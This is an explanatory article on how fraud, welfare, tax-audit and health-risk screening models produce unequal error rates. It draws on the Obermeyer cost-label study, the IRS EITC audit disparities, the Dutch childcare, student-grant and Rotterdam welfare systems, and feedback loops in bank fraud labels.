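# Unequal error rates and historical bias in fraud, insurance and health-risk screening models

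## How a screening model flags people and how it errs

A screening model is a statistical model that picks out a few people or cases from a large number for closer attention. Banks use such models to spot fraudulent account applications, welfare agencies to choose which benefit claims to check, insurers to choose which claims to investigate, and hospitals to find patients whose health may soon get worse. Organisations use these models because few have the staff to examine every case by hand, and most people checked at random would have nothing wrong.

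All of these models make mistakes, and they often make more of them for some groups than for others. A fraud model may wrongly flag foreign nationals more often than citizens, and a clinical model may miss sick patients more often at one hospital than at another. This is partly because the models learn from records of earlier cases. If investigators checked some people more than others, or doctors gave some patients less care, the records reflect those differences and a model can reproduce them.

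This kind of prediction is now routine in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. They found that 70% used AI to predict risks for inpatients (sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a typical target) and 59% used it to identify high-risk outpatients for follow-up. These are shares of hospitals, so they don't show how many patients each model scored or how often it was wrong.

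Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has moved more slowly. It spent £311.2 billion on benefits and pensions in 2025-26, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The auditor's earlier report, *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), counted one machine learning model in live use and four in development or testing. The live model scores requests for advances, which tide people over until their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of requests at almost a million a year. In October 2026 the department told Parliament that it used no AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). That answer is consistent with using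 a model that sends payment requests to staff for checking. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions.

### From past cases to a flag

*Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually open account of what goes into a fraud model. It presents an artificial dataset, safe to publish, that imitates real online account applications to a large consumer bank. The fraudsters steal or invent an identity, open an account, and then use up its credit line or receive illicit payments through it. Each application has thirty details, including the applicant's employment status, whether the phone number is valid, and how often applications come from the same postcode. It also has a label, the recorded outcome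 (fraud or no fraud) that the model learns to predict.

A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings until fraudulent past applications tend to get higher scores than honest ones. Jesus and colleagues train on applications from the first six months and test on those from the last two months. This split by time is common in fraud work, where a live model always scores cases newer than those it was trained on.

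The model then gives each new application a score, usually between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that fraud is more likely. The bank chooses a threshold and flags every application that scores above it. In this case, the bank refused every application it flagged.

A hospital can use the same kind of model to choose patients for follow-up care, with the aim of reducing readmissions within thirty days of discharge. The past cases are earlier patients, the inputs are their diagnoses, test results and previous admissions, and the label is whether each patient was readmitted within thirty days. The model scores each new patient on the day of discharge, and if the score is above the threshold, a nurse calls within the week to check medicines and book an appointment. The threshold may well depend on how many calls the nurses can make. If they can make fifty a week, the hospital sets the threshold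 so that the model flags fifty patients a week.

In both settings, people choose the threshold for flagging someone. Lowering it catches more fraud, or more patients in trouble, but also wrongly flags more people, and raising it does the reverse.

### Four outcomes and the measures built from them

Here, "the condition" means whatever the model screens for, whether fraud or illness. A true positive is a case with the condition that the model flags, and a false positive is a case without the condition that it flags. A false negative is a case with the condition that the model doesn't flag, and a true negative is a case without the condition that it doesn't flag.

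Organisations running a live system rarely see all four counts. A bank that refuses an applicant, for instance, never learns whether that person was a fraudster. An invented example is therefore the clearest way to show how the counts relate.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 account applications, 1% are fraudulent. (In the data that Jesus and colleagues describe, the monthly share ranges from 0.85% to 1.5%.) The model catches 60% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest applications. It therefore flags 600 of the 1,000 fraudulent applications (true positives, TP) and misses 400 (false negatives, FN). It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones (false positives, FP) and passes 94,050 (true negatives, TN). These counts give the following standard measures.

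| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | 1,000 / 100,000 = 1% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 5,550 / 100,000 = 5.55% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 4,950 / 99,000 = 5% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 400 / 1,000 = 40% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 600 / 5,550 = 10.8% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − precision | 4,950 / 5,550 = 89.2% |
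| False positive share | FP / everyone | 4,950 / 100,000 = 4.95% |

Only about 11% of the flags are correct. The flags are still informative, since a flagged application is almost eleven times as likely to be fraudulent as one drawn at random. Most flags are wrong because honest applicants outnumber fraudsters by 99 to 1, so 5% of the honest applicants is many more people than 60% of the fraudsters. For half the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than about 0.6% of honest applicants while still catching 60% of the fraud.

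Moving the threshold helps only to a limited extent. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false positive rate to 2% but also cuts the share of fraud caught to 40%. The bank then wrongly flags 1,980 people instead of 4,950, but it misses another 200 frauds, and precision is still only 17%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases the model gets right, is close to useless at such low base rates. It is 94.65% here, while a model that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

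Most confusion between these measures comes from their denominators. The false positive rate is the fraction of honest applicants that the system flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged files that turn out to contain fraud. The false positive share is the number of wrong flags divided by everyone in the group, and some papers loosely call it the false positive rate. When 1% of applicants commit fraud, the two are close, since a false positive rate of 5% corresponds to a false positive share of 4.95%. But in a clinic where 40% of patients have the condition, a false positive rate of 10% corresponds to a share of only 6%. A healthier clinic with the same false positive rate would have a higher share, so comparing the two clinics by share would wrongly suggest that their false positive rates differ.

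The base rate in the formulas is the proportion of claimants who commit fraud. DWP told Parliament that benefit fraud was 2.2%, but that is a proportion of spending, which the department estimates by checking a statistical sample of claims, so it can't be used as the base rate.

One further measure applies to the score itself, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the condition equally often, whatever their group. In symbols, for every score *s* and any two groups A and B:

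P(condition | score = *s*, group A) = P(condition | score = *s*, group B)

Suppose that among applicants who score 0.3, 30% of the younger ones commit fraud but only 15% of the older ones do. The score then overstates the risk for older applicants relative to younger ones, and a bank that refuses everyone above 0.3 refuses some older people on weaker evidence of fraud.

### Unequal errors and unequal flags

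In a second group of 100,000 applicants, fraud is just as common and the model catches the same share of it, but the false positive rate is 10%. An honest person in this group has a one-in-ten chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with one in twenty in the first group. The model therefore makes 9,900 wrong flags instead of 4,950. Precision drops to 5.7%, with more than sixteen wrong flags for each correct one, up from about eight.

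The model flags the second group nearly twice as often as the first, which is the difference an outsider would most easily notice. A gap in flag rates can arise without a gap in error rates, so it does not by itself show that the model is unfair. In the table below, the share of fraud caught stays at 60% while the other quantities vary.

| Group | Base rate | False positive rate | Flag rate | Precision |
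|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 1% | 5% | 5.55% | 10.8% |
| Doubled false positive rate | 1% | 10% | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| Doubled false positive rate and doubled base rate | 2% | 10% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Same error rates, five times the base rate | 5% | 5% | 7.75% | 38.7% |

The model flags a larger share of applicants in the group where fraud is five times as common, but only because more of them commit fraud. An honest applicant in that group has the same 5% risk of being flagged as one in the original group.

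The case in which both the base rate and the false positive rate double is much easier to misread. Precision is almost the same as in the original group, so an agency looking only at flag rates and precision could conclude that the model flags the group more often only because fraud is more common in it. But honest applicants in that group are also twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The British advances model shows a similar combination. In DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to be flagged, with about equal precision if a refusal by staff counts as a correct flag. No setting removes every gap at once, because when base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot in practice equalise precision and both error rates.

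### Which error does the harm

How much this matters to the person screened depends on what a flag leads to. In punitive screening, a flag leads to a burden, such as a fraud investigation, a delayed payment or a refusal, while in assistive screening it leads to help, such as a nurse's call, an earlier scan or a place on a care programme.

False positives are the most worrying error in punitive screening. When a bank screens applicants for fraud, a false positive denies an honest person an account, whereas a missed fraudster gets an account and the bank absorbs the loss. Such losses push organisations towards lower thresholds for flagging people. Jesus and colleagues note that a drop of a few percentage points in a model's performance often means millions in fraud losses, so banks have little room to give up performance for fairness. But honest applicants bear the harm of false positives and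 have no say in how the bank weighs that harm against its fraud losses.

In assistive screening, false negatives cause most of the harm, because patients who need a call from a nurse do not get one. A false positive wastes some of a nurse's time, which is a modest harm unless calls are scarce and the wasted one would have gone to a sicker patient.

Equal flag rates can hide this kind of harm. For example, a model might screen two groups of 5,000 discharged patients, each with 750 who will be back in hospital within the month. It flags 500 patients in each group, so the flag rates are equal. But 250 of the flagged patients in the first group will return, compared with only 150 in the second. The false negative rate is therefore 67% in the first group and 80% in the second, and 100 more patients in the second group go home without the help they needed.

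Whether screening is punitive or assistive depends on the consequences of a flag, so the same model can be both. A cancer-screening flag offers help, but it may also put a healthy person through weeks of worry and a needle biopsy. An insurer could use the same health-risk score to offer extra care or to question a claim.

### What counts as a group

The groups in these examples could be demographic or operational. Demographic subgroups divide people by characteristics such as sex, age, ethnicity, nationality or income. Operational subgroups divide cases by how, where or when they reached the model, for instance by hospital, scanner make, application channel (online or telephone) or month.

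Discrimination law and public argument mostly concern demographic subgroups, but operational subgroups, such as applications grouped by month, can produce gaps just as large. In the bank data, the fraud rate varies from month to month. If the model consistently caught 60% of fraud and wrongly flagged 5% of honest applicants, its precision would be about 9% in a month with 0.85% fraud and about 15% in a month with 1.5%. An analyst who compared one group's applications from the low-fraud month with another's from the high-fraud month would find a difference in precision that had nothing to do with the applicants' age or income.

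The two kinds also overlap. Older people may be more likely to apply by telephone, and a hospital in a poor district treats mostly poor patients. A fault in one channel or one hospital's records can therefore appear in the statistics as a gap between old and young or between rich and poor. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely to use predictive AI than those in less deprived areas, after allowing for other differences between hospitals. Where screening is assistive, patients at a hospital without a model cannot be flagged for help by one.

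## The outcome the model is trained to predict

A hospital that phones discharged patients wants to reach those whose health is getting worse, but it trains its model to predict readmission. A patient who gets worse at home and can't travel to a hospital has no readmission on record, so that patient looks like a success in the training data. Readmission is a proxy label, a recorded outcome used in place of the one that matters. Most screening models use proxy labels because illness and dishonesty are hard to record directly, while bills, admissions and refused claims are already in a database.

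A proxy label does limited harm if it is equally wrong for everyone, but if it understates need in one group more than in another, a model can predict the label accurately and still send help to the wrong people. More data and better training won't solve this, since they only bring the model's scores closer to the label. The usual tests won't reveal it either if they measure errors against the same label.

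### A health score that predicted cost

The founding study of this problem is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). It examined a commercial model that American health systems and insurers used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, models of this type scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the model's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later medical records. Outside researchers seldom get such access to a commercial model.

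The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The model used each patient's age and sex, but not race, and their insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The hospital automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

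Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, and worse kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The model flagged Black patients more often than White patients. They made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. They were also much sicker, with 1.9 active conditions on average against 1.2 for White patients, and on that basis the model should have flagged even more of them. Someone looking only at flag rates would have concluded that it flagged too many.

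### How predicting cost hides illness

The model was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year. Spending depends on how ill people are, but also on how much care they get. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for White patients. Black patients had less planned surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis.

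Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons but don't work out how much each contributes. Poorer patients can find it hard to get to a clinic or take time off work, even when they have insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients trust the health system less. In an earlier trial that the paper cites, Black patients accepted more of the preventive care offered when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

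A model trained to predict spending gives lower scores to patients on whom less is spent, even if they are equally sick. In a hypothetical example, a hospital spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on patients in group A and $1,600 on patients in group B. A model that forecasts spending perfectly will predict $8,000 for a group A patient with four conditions and for a group B patient with five. If the threshold for getting a nurse is $8,000, patients in group B need one more condition than patients in group A to qualify. This happens even if group membership is not among the model's inputs, because last year's bills and specialist visits are, and they reflect the difference in spending.

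The same reasoning explains why the real model passed a calibration test. Because the label is an amount, the test compares the groups' average outcomes at each score. For any score *s*, Obermeyer and colleagues found roughly this pattern:

E(cost | score = *s*, Black) ≈ E(cost | score = *s*, White)

E(illness | score = *s*, Black) > E(illness | score = *s*, White)

Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 and $4,995. An analyst who checked the scores only against actual costs would therefore have approved the model. But if equally sick patients cost different amounts, a model that predicts cost accurately will still give skewed predictions of health.

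### What a different label achieved

The study's most quoted result is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure comes from a simulation that involved no retraining. The researchers compared White patients just above the threshold with Black patients just below it, and swapped them when the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no hospital knows when it scores them. The 46.5% therefore shows how large the disparity was, but a retrained model should not be expected to reach it.

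The retraining experiments give a better idea of what is achievable. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without race, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table shows who was in the top 3% of scores under each model.

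| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new top group accounted for less of total spending, 12.1% instead of 16.5%, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs, which are the costs a care programme has the best chance of preventing.

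Doctors' judgement increased the share of Black patients in the programme much less than selection by predicted health would have. The patients who joined were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. This is strong evidence that the problem extended beyond one hospital. When the company and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This test used past data, though, and Obermeyer and colleagues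 describe putting the change into a live product as a goal for later.

Avoidable cost would have been a better label than total cost, even for saving money, because care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies and increase spending on things like primary care. Obermeyer and colleagues accept up to a point that cost was a reasonable label, since the programmes exist partly to save money. They note that the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used models by how well they predicted cost, and that non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar models.

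None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones a nurse can help most. Counts of chronic conditions also come from medical records, so they leave out illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap at the 97th percentile was wider than 26.3%.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues called cost prediction the industry-wide approach. It is hard to tell from adoption figures how far that has changed. In the survey by Richwine and colleagues, the hospitals that use AI to identify high-risk outpatients could be using models that predict cost, illness or something else.

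### Which unpaid tax to look for

Tax audits are also a form of punitive screening, and the choice of label can decide which group bears the burden. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, published in the February 2025 issue of *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is a range because the IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighbourhoods. At the low end, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others.

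Much of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so if it exceeds the tax someone owes, the government pays them the difference. Black taxpayers made 21% of EITC claims but faced 43% of EITC audits, according to KSL's *IRS acts to address wide disparity in audit rates*.

The IRS selected returns for audit through a largely automatic process that did not consider race. Elzayn and colleagues grouped claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) by how much tax they had underreported. In every group, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others, so larger debts did not explain the gap in audit rates.

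The researchers found that much of the explanation lay in what the IRS was looking for. EITC claimants can underpay by claiming too much credit, often for a child who doesn't qualify, or by hiding income, often from a small business. The main IRS selection programme targeted overclaimed credits. To measure the effect of this choice, the researchers used nearly 72,000 research audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS picks returns for these audits at random and checks them almost line by line. The researchers simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of the EITC returns in this sample for audit, matching the actual rate in 2014. Some simulations ranked returns by a model's predictions, and others by the true amounts that the research audits had uncovered.

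| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The actual audit rates in 2014 were 3.00% for Black claimants and 1.04% for others, very close to the rates in the simulation where the model predicted overclaims. This supports the view that the choice of target drove much of the disparity, though the details of the IRS's model are confidential.

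The choice of target matters because wrongly claimed dependants and hidden business income are spread differently by race. Auditors found a wrongly claimed dependant on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. One likely reason is that a smaller share of Black couples are married, and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support that child. The amount at stake in these errors is limited, since the largest possible EITC in 2014 was $6,143. Hidden business income has no such limit, and the claimants who hid the most were disproportionately not Black.

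Some of the gap between the two groups came from prediction errors. Ranking by true overclaims produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, while ranking by predicted overclaims produced a gap of 1.75. A better model with the same label could therefore have narrowed the gap but not removed it.

Searching for total underreported tax would cost more. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. In the simulations, switching to total underreported tax raised the share of audited returns with such income from 3% to 93%, and the cost of examining EITC returns rose nearly tenfold. The average underreporting found per return rose by about $4,200, so the gain still far exceeded the added cost. But that gain is measured by the amount auditors would propose, before any appeals or unpaid bills. An agency with a fixed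 staff would also have to do fewer EITC audits.

The switch would also reverse the gap in audit rates, with the model selecting other claimants almost four times as often as Black claimants. A gap in this direction could be defended on the grounds that audits should target the largest debts, but part of it is prediction error, because ranking claimants by their true debts gives a ratio of only about 2.2.

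### What the tax agency did

The IRS quickly accepted the main finding. Its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, sent Senator Ron Wyden initial findings in May 2023. That September, the IRS (2023) told Congress that internal work had validated the study's general results. By then, the IRS had changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and it promised to publish the results of two pilot schemes.

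The largest change was in the number of audits. The IRS division that handles most EITC cases started 183,607 EITC audits in fiscal year 2023 and 86,521 in 2024, a drop of 53%, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). As a result, fewer Black claimants are audited. But if the selection method stays the same, halving the audits halves the rate for every group, and a Black claimant is still about three times as likely as another claimant to be audited.

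The IRS introduced a new scoring model for selecting audits in 2024. That August, it started a pilot that picks EITC returns for audits of business expenses, partly to explore the finding by Elzayn and colleagues. A second pilot was to test a machine learning model against the existing selection rules. In May 2025, TIGTA reported that the IRS had no results yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

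*Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the measure the IRS used to judge its audit selections was also flawed. The IRS tracks the "no-change rate", the share of audits that produce no extra tax, and takes a low rate as a sign that it is auditing the right people. But if a taxpayer never answers the audit letters, the IRS disallows the claim and records a change. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. Since the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it could end up selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax. GAO recommended calculating the rate without these cases, and in January 2025 that recommendation and five others were still open.

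Since then the IRS has lost much of the capacity it would need to switch to harder audits. New audits of individual returns fell by 30% between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025*. Taxgirl (2026) reports that the extra tax proposed after field audits, which examine a taxpayer's books in detail, dropped from $24.1 billion in 2023 to $19.1 billion in 2025, while the amount from cheaper mail audits rose to $7.7 billion in 2025. These totals cover all taxpayers, so they don't show how the IRS now chooses among EITC claimants. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the IRS uses AI in audit selection but no longer has enough skilled staff to support or develop new tools.

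The IRS is also under pressure to keep looking for overclaims. *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the rate of improper payments on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025. Audits still fall overwhelmingly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, according to *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026).

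### Testing a label before training

Medical spending reflects only the illness that gets treated, and credit overclaims are only one part of unpaid tax. In both cases, the part the label missed was unevenly spread between Black people and others, so leaving race out of the model did not prevent racial disparities.

The remedies differ, however. The health programme was meant for patients with complex needs, and cost was a poor measure of need. The IRS had an adequate measure of overclaims and had decided to pursue them, so changing its label would mean changing its policy. A test can show who would bear the consequences of each choice, but it can't determine which kind of unpaid tax an agency ought to pursue.

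Much of the testing can happen before anyone trains a model. It requires past cases with records of both the proposed label and a better measure of the real target. For fraud or tax, these should be randomly selected cases that were fully checked. A hospital can link bills to diagnoses and test results.

The simplest check is to compare the label across groups among people with the same value of the better measure. This would have revealed the $1,801 difference in spending between equally ill Black and White patients, which was enough to predict the bias.

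The next step is to rank the past cases by the true value of each candidate label, flag as many as the organisation could handle, and see which groups the flagged cases come from. Elzayn and colleagues did this when they ranked tax returns by the amounts auditors had found. This ranking involves no prediction, so any gap between groups comes from the label and the real differences between them. If that gap is unacceptable, better predictions of the same label may not remove it.

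Training a quick model on each candidate label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with their three, is worthwhile only after that. Any further gap comes from prediction error, which better inputs may reduce.

Someone should also read a sample of the case files the labels come from. In the IRS records, an unanswered letter and a proven overclaim could both count as a successful audit, and a statistical test that treated those records as correct would miss the difference. The better measure should be checked in the same way, and ideally against a second source. To do this, Obermeyer and colleagues used blood tests and blood pressure readings alongside diagnoses.

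## How past investigations and past care shape the training data

An agency can choose the right label and still train its model on misleading records. An agency discovers a fraudulent claim only if someone investigates it, and a hospital detects an infection only if someone orders a test. The records therefore reflect staff decisions about whom to check, what counts as fraud or illness, and what to write down. A model trained on them cannot separate those decisions from people's actual behaviour or health.

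Much of the evidence comes from three Dutch systems that the authorities later withdrew under criticism. The tax authorities began scoring applications for childcare benefits in 2013. The student finance agency, DUO, scored students from 2012 to 2023 to find those who falsely claimed the larger grant for students living away from their parents. Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021.

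### Whom the agencies checked

An agency knows the true outcome only for the people it decided to check. This is the selective labels problem, and it can make two equally honest groups look different.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 10,000 benefit claimants, 500 of whom cheat. The agency checks 1,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, choosing at random within each group, and its investigators never make a mistake. They find 50 cheats in group A and 100 in group B.

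If the agency records everyone it has not caught cheating as honest, 0.5% of group A and 1% of group B will be recorded as cheats. A model trained on those records will tend to give group B higher scores, although the groups behave identically. Training only on the people the agency checked removes the difference, since 5% of them cheated in each group. This works only because the agency picked them at random. Suppose half of the checks on group B follow tips from neighbours instead, and a fifth of the tips are right. The 1,000 random checks find 50 cheats and the 1,000 tips lead to 200 more, so the cheating rate among the people checked in group B rises to 12.5%.

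| How the agency picked people in group B | Who is in the training data | Recorded cheating, group A | Recorded cheating, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Everyone, with unchecked people counted as honest | 0.5% | 1% |
| At random | Checked people only | 5% | 5% |
| Half at random, half from tips | Checked people only | 5% | 12.5% |

If investigators choose whom to investigate in group B on hunches that are worse than chance, the group's files will instead make it look more honest than it is.

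Rotterdam trained its welfare fraud model only on people it had investigated, and it had not chosen them all at random. The city pays welfare to about 30,000 people, and the training data covered 12,707 past investigations, according to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Some investigations began with a random draw, some with an anonymous tip, and others with a sweep of a whole category, such as all men in one postcode. About half of the people in the data had broken the rules. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that obtained the model, learned from internal documents that the figure was about 21% in a random sample of recipients. A group selected mainly through accurate tips would therefore appear to break the rules more often than a group selected mainly at random. The city declined to say which people had been selected by which method.

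The files also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880. Age still became the model's most influential input, and being young raised a person's score. A pattern learned from 52 cases could be due to chance or to how investigators chose those people.

Officials in the childcare system chose whom to investigate partly by nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authorities responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality by investigating all 6,047 applicants who had it. After a sweep like that, an agency's files will contain most of the errors that Ghanaian applicants made and a much smaller share of other applicants' errors. The tax authorities built their risk model from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, so a new application scored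 higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. They also approved low-scoring applications automatically, so mistakes in those applications were less likely to be found.

### How investigators judged them

Choosing people to investigate at random does not correct labels that investigators get wrong. Suppose an agency checks 1,000 people at random in each of two groups, and 50 in each have cheated. If investigators catch all the cheaters but also wrongly find fraud among 2% of the honest people in one group and 6% in the other, the recorded fraud rates are 6.9% and 10.7%.

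Dutch officials could accuse parents of fraud over a missing signature or a late payment of their own contribution to childcare costs. The tax authorities also had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which Amnesty International calls a perverse incentive to seize money whether or not an accusation was right. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in January 2021. The model was one cause, along with harsh repayment rules and officials who refused to explain their decisions.

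Rotterdam's label put deliberate cheating and honest mistakes in one category. Welfare recipients must immediately report small changes in their finances or household, through a procedure that many of them don't understand. Someone who reads Dutch poorly is presumably more likely to make a mistake, and a model trained on such a label can treat weak Dutch as a sign of dishonesty.

A 2011 change in the law lowered the standard of proof in student cases. DUO no longer had to show that a student lived with a parent, only that it was plausible that the student did not live at the registered address. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* describes the case of Maureen, who lived with her grandmother and was about to leave for an internship in Curaçao. Inspectors found few of her belongings because her suitcases were already at her mother's house, and DUO withdrew her grant. In another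 case, inspectors relied on three neighbours who had never seen "a student" at Mohammed's address. He combined his studies with an internship and a job as a taxi driver.

Journalists reported that over 6,000 students objected to such decisions and that one in five succeeded. Students also won about a quarter of nearly 1,500 court cases. These reversals don't give the overall error rate, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Some wrong decisions also stood because students missed the six-week deadline.

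*Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (Pombal, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) shows how false fraud findings affect a model. The researchers used more than 500,000 real account applications to a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They divided the applicants at random into two invented groups, A and B, with equal fraud rates. In the training data, they then relabelled honest members of group A as fraudsters until that group's recorded fraud rate was double group B's. They left the test data unchanged, and repeated the procedure on ten versions of the dataset with several types of model.

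The resulting models wrongly flagged honest members of group A more often than those of group B. The gap was even wider than in a version where group A actually committed twice as much fraud, because the false labels also made fraud in group A harder to recognise. Wrong labels can also help a group. When the researchers took a group that committed twice as much fraud and relabelled enough of its fraudsters as honest to hide the difference, the models' error rates were roughly equal between the groups.

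### Which traits staff recorded

Past casework also shapes some inputs. Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED counted 54 that came from caseworkers' subjective judgements, such as whether someone could influence others or had dressed suitably for a job application.

The system then converted any comment in one field into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as a note that the person did. The model could therefore learn from the field only whether a caseworker had written something, and caseworkers commented less often on the attitude of clients with poor Dutch. For one profile that the journalists tested, a young migrant worker, the missing comments raised the score slightly.

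Caseworkers described what might help or hinder someone in finding work, and the model used these descriptions to predict rule-breaking. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention the model, so they had no reason to write with it in mind. About half the people in the data also had a 0 in the field for their native language, and the city could not explain what the 0 meant.

### When flags become the next training data

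Banks can't tell which of the applicants they refused were honest, but they commonly record them all as fraudsters and train the next model on those labels (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022, *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*).

In the earlier example of 100,000 account applications, the bank would record 600 real fraudsters and 4,950 honest people in this way. It would miss another 400 fraudsters until they used up their credit. Its records would then list 5,950 people as fraudsters, and 83% of them would be honest.

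The bank also can't measure its true error rate from these records. When it tests a second model on them, only 94,050 applicants appear as honest. If the bank sets the threshold to flag 5% of those, it wrongly flags about 4,700 people. If the second model has also learned to flag the 4,950 people whom the first one wrongly flagged, the true false positive rate is almost 10%, while the bank believes it is 5%.

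Pombal and colleagues tested this loop on more than 500,000 real account applications from eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent. They trained the first model on three months of data, set its threshold on the fourth and tested it on the fifth. They then repeated the process with a new model, moving forward one month each time, for four rounds in all. From the second round on, the "fraud" examples were the applicants earlier models had flagged plus the fraudsters those models had missed. In each round they tried 50 settings, kept the best-performing model and set its threshold for an apparent false positive rate of 5%. They could measure the real rate because they had kept the original labels, which they treated as the truth.

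The real false positive rate roughly tripled between the first and last rounds. The gap between older and younger applicants also widened, and a bank relying on its own records would not have noticed. The real gap still tended to grow when each age group had its own threshold, chosen to equalise the false positive rates in the contaminated records. Dropping the oldest data, as many companies do, seemed to bring the apparent error rate closer to the real one but increased the difference between age groups.

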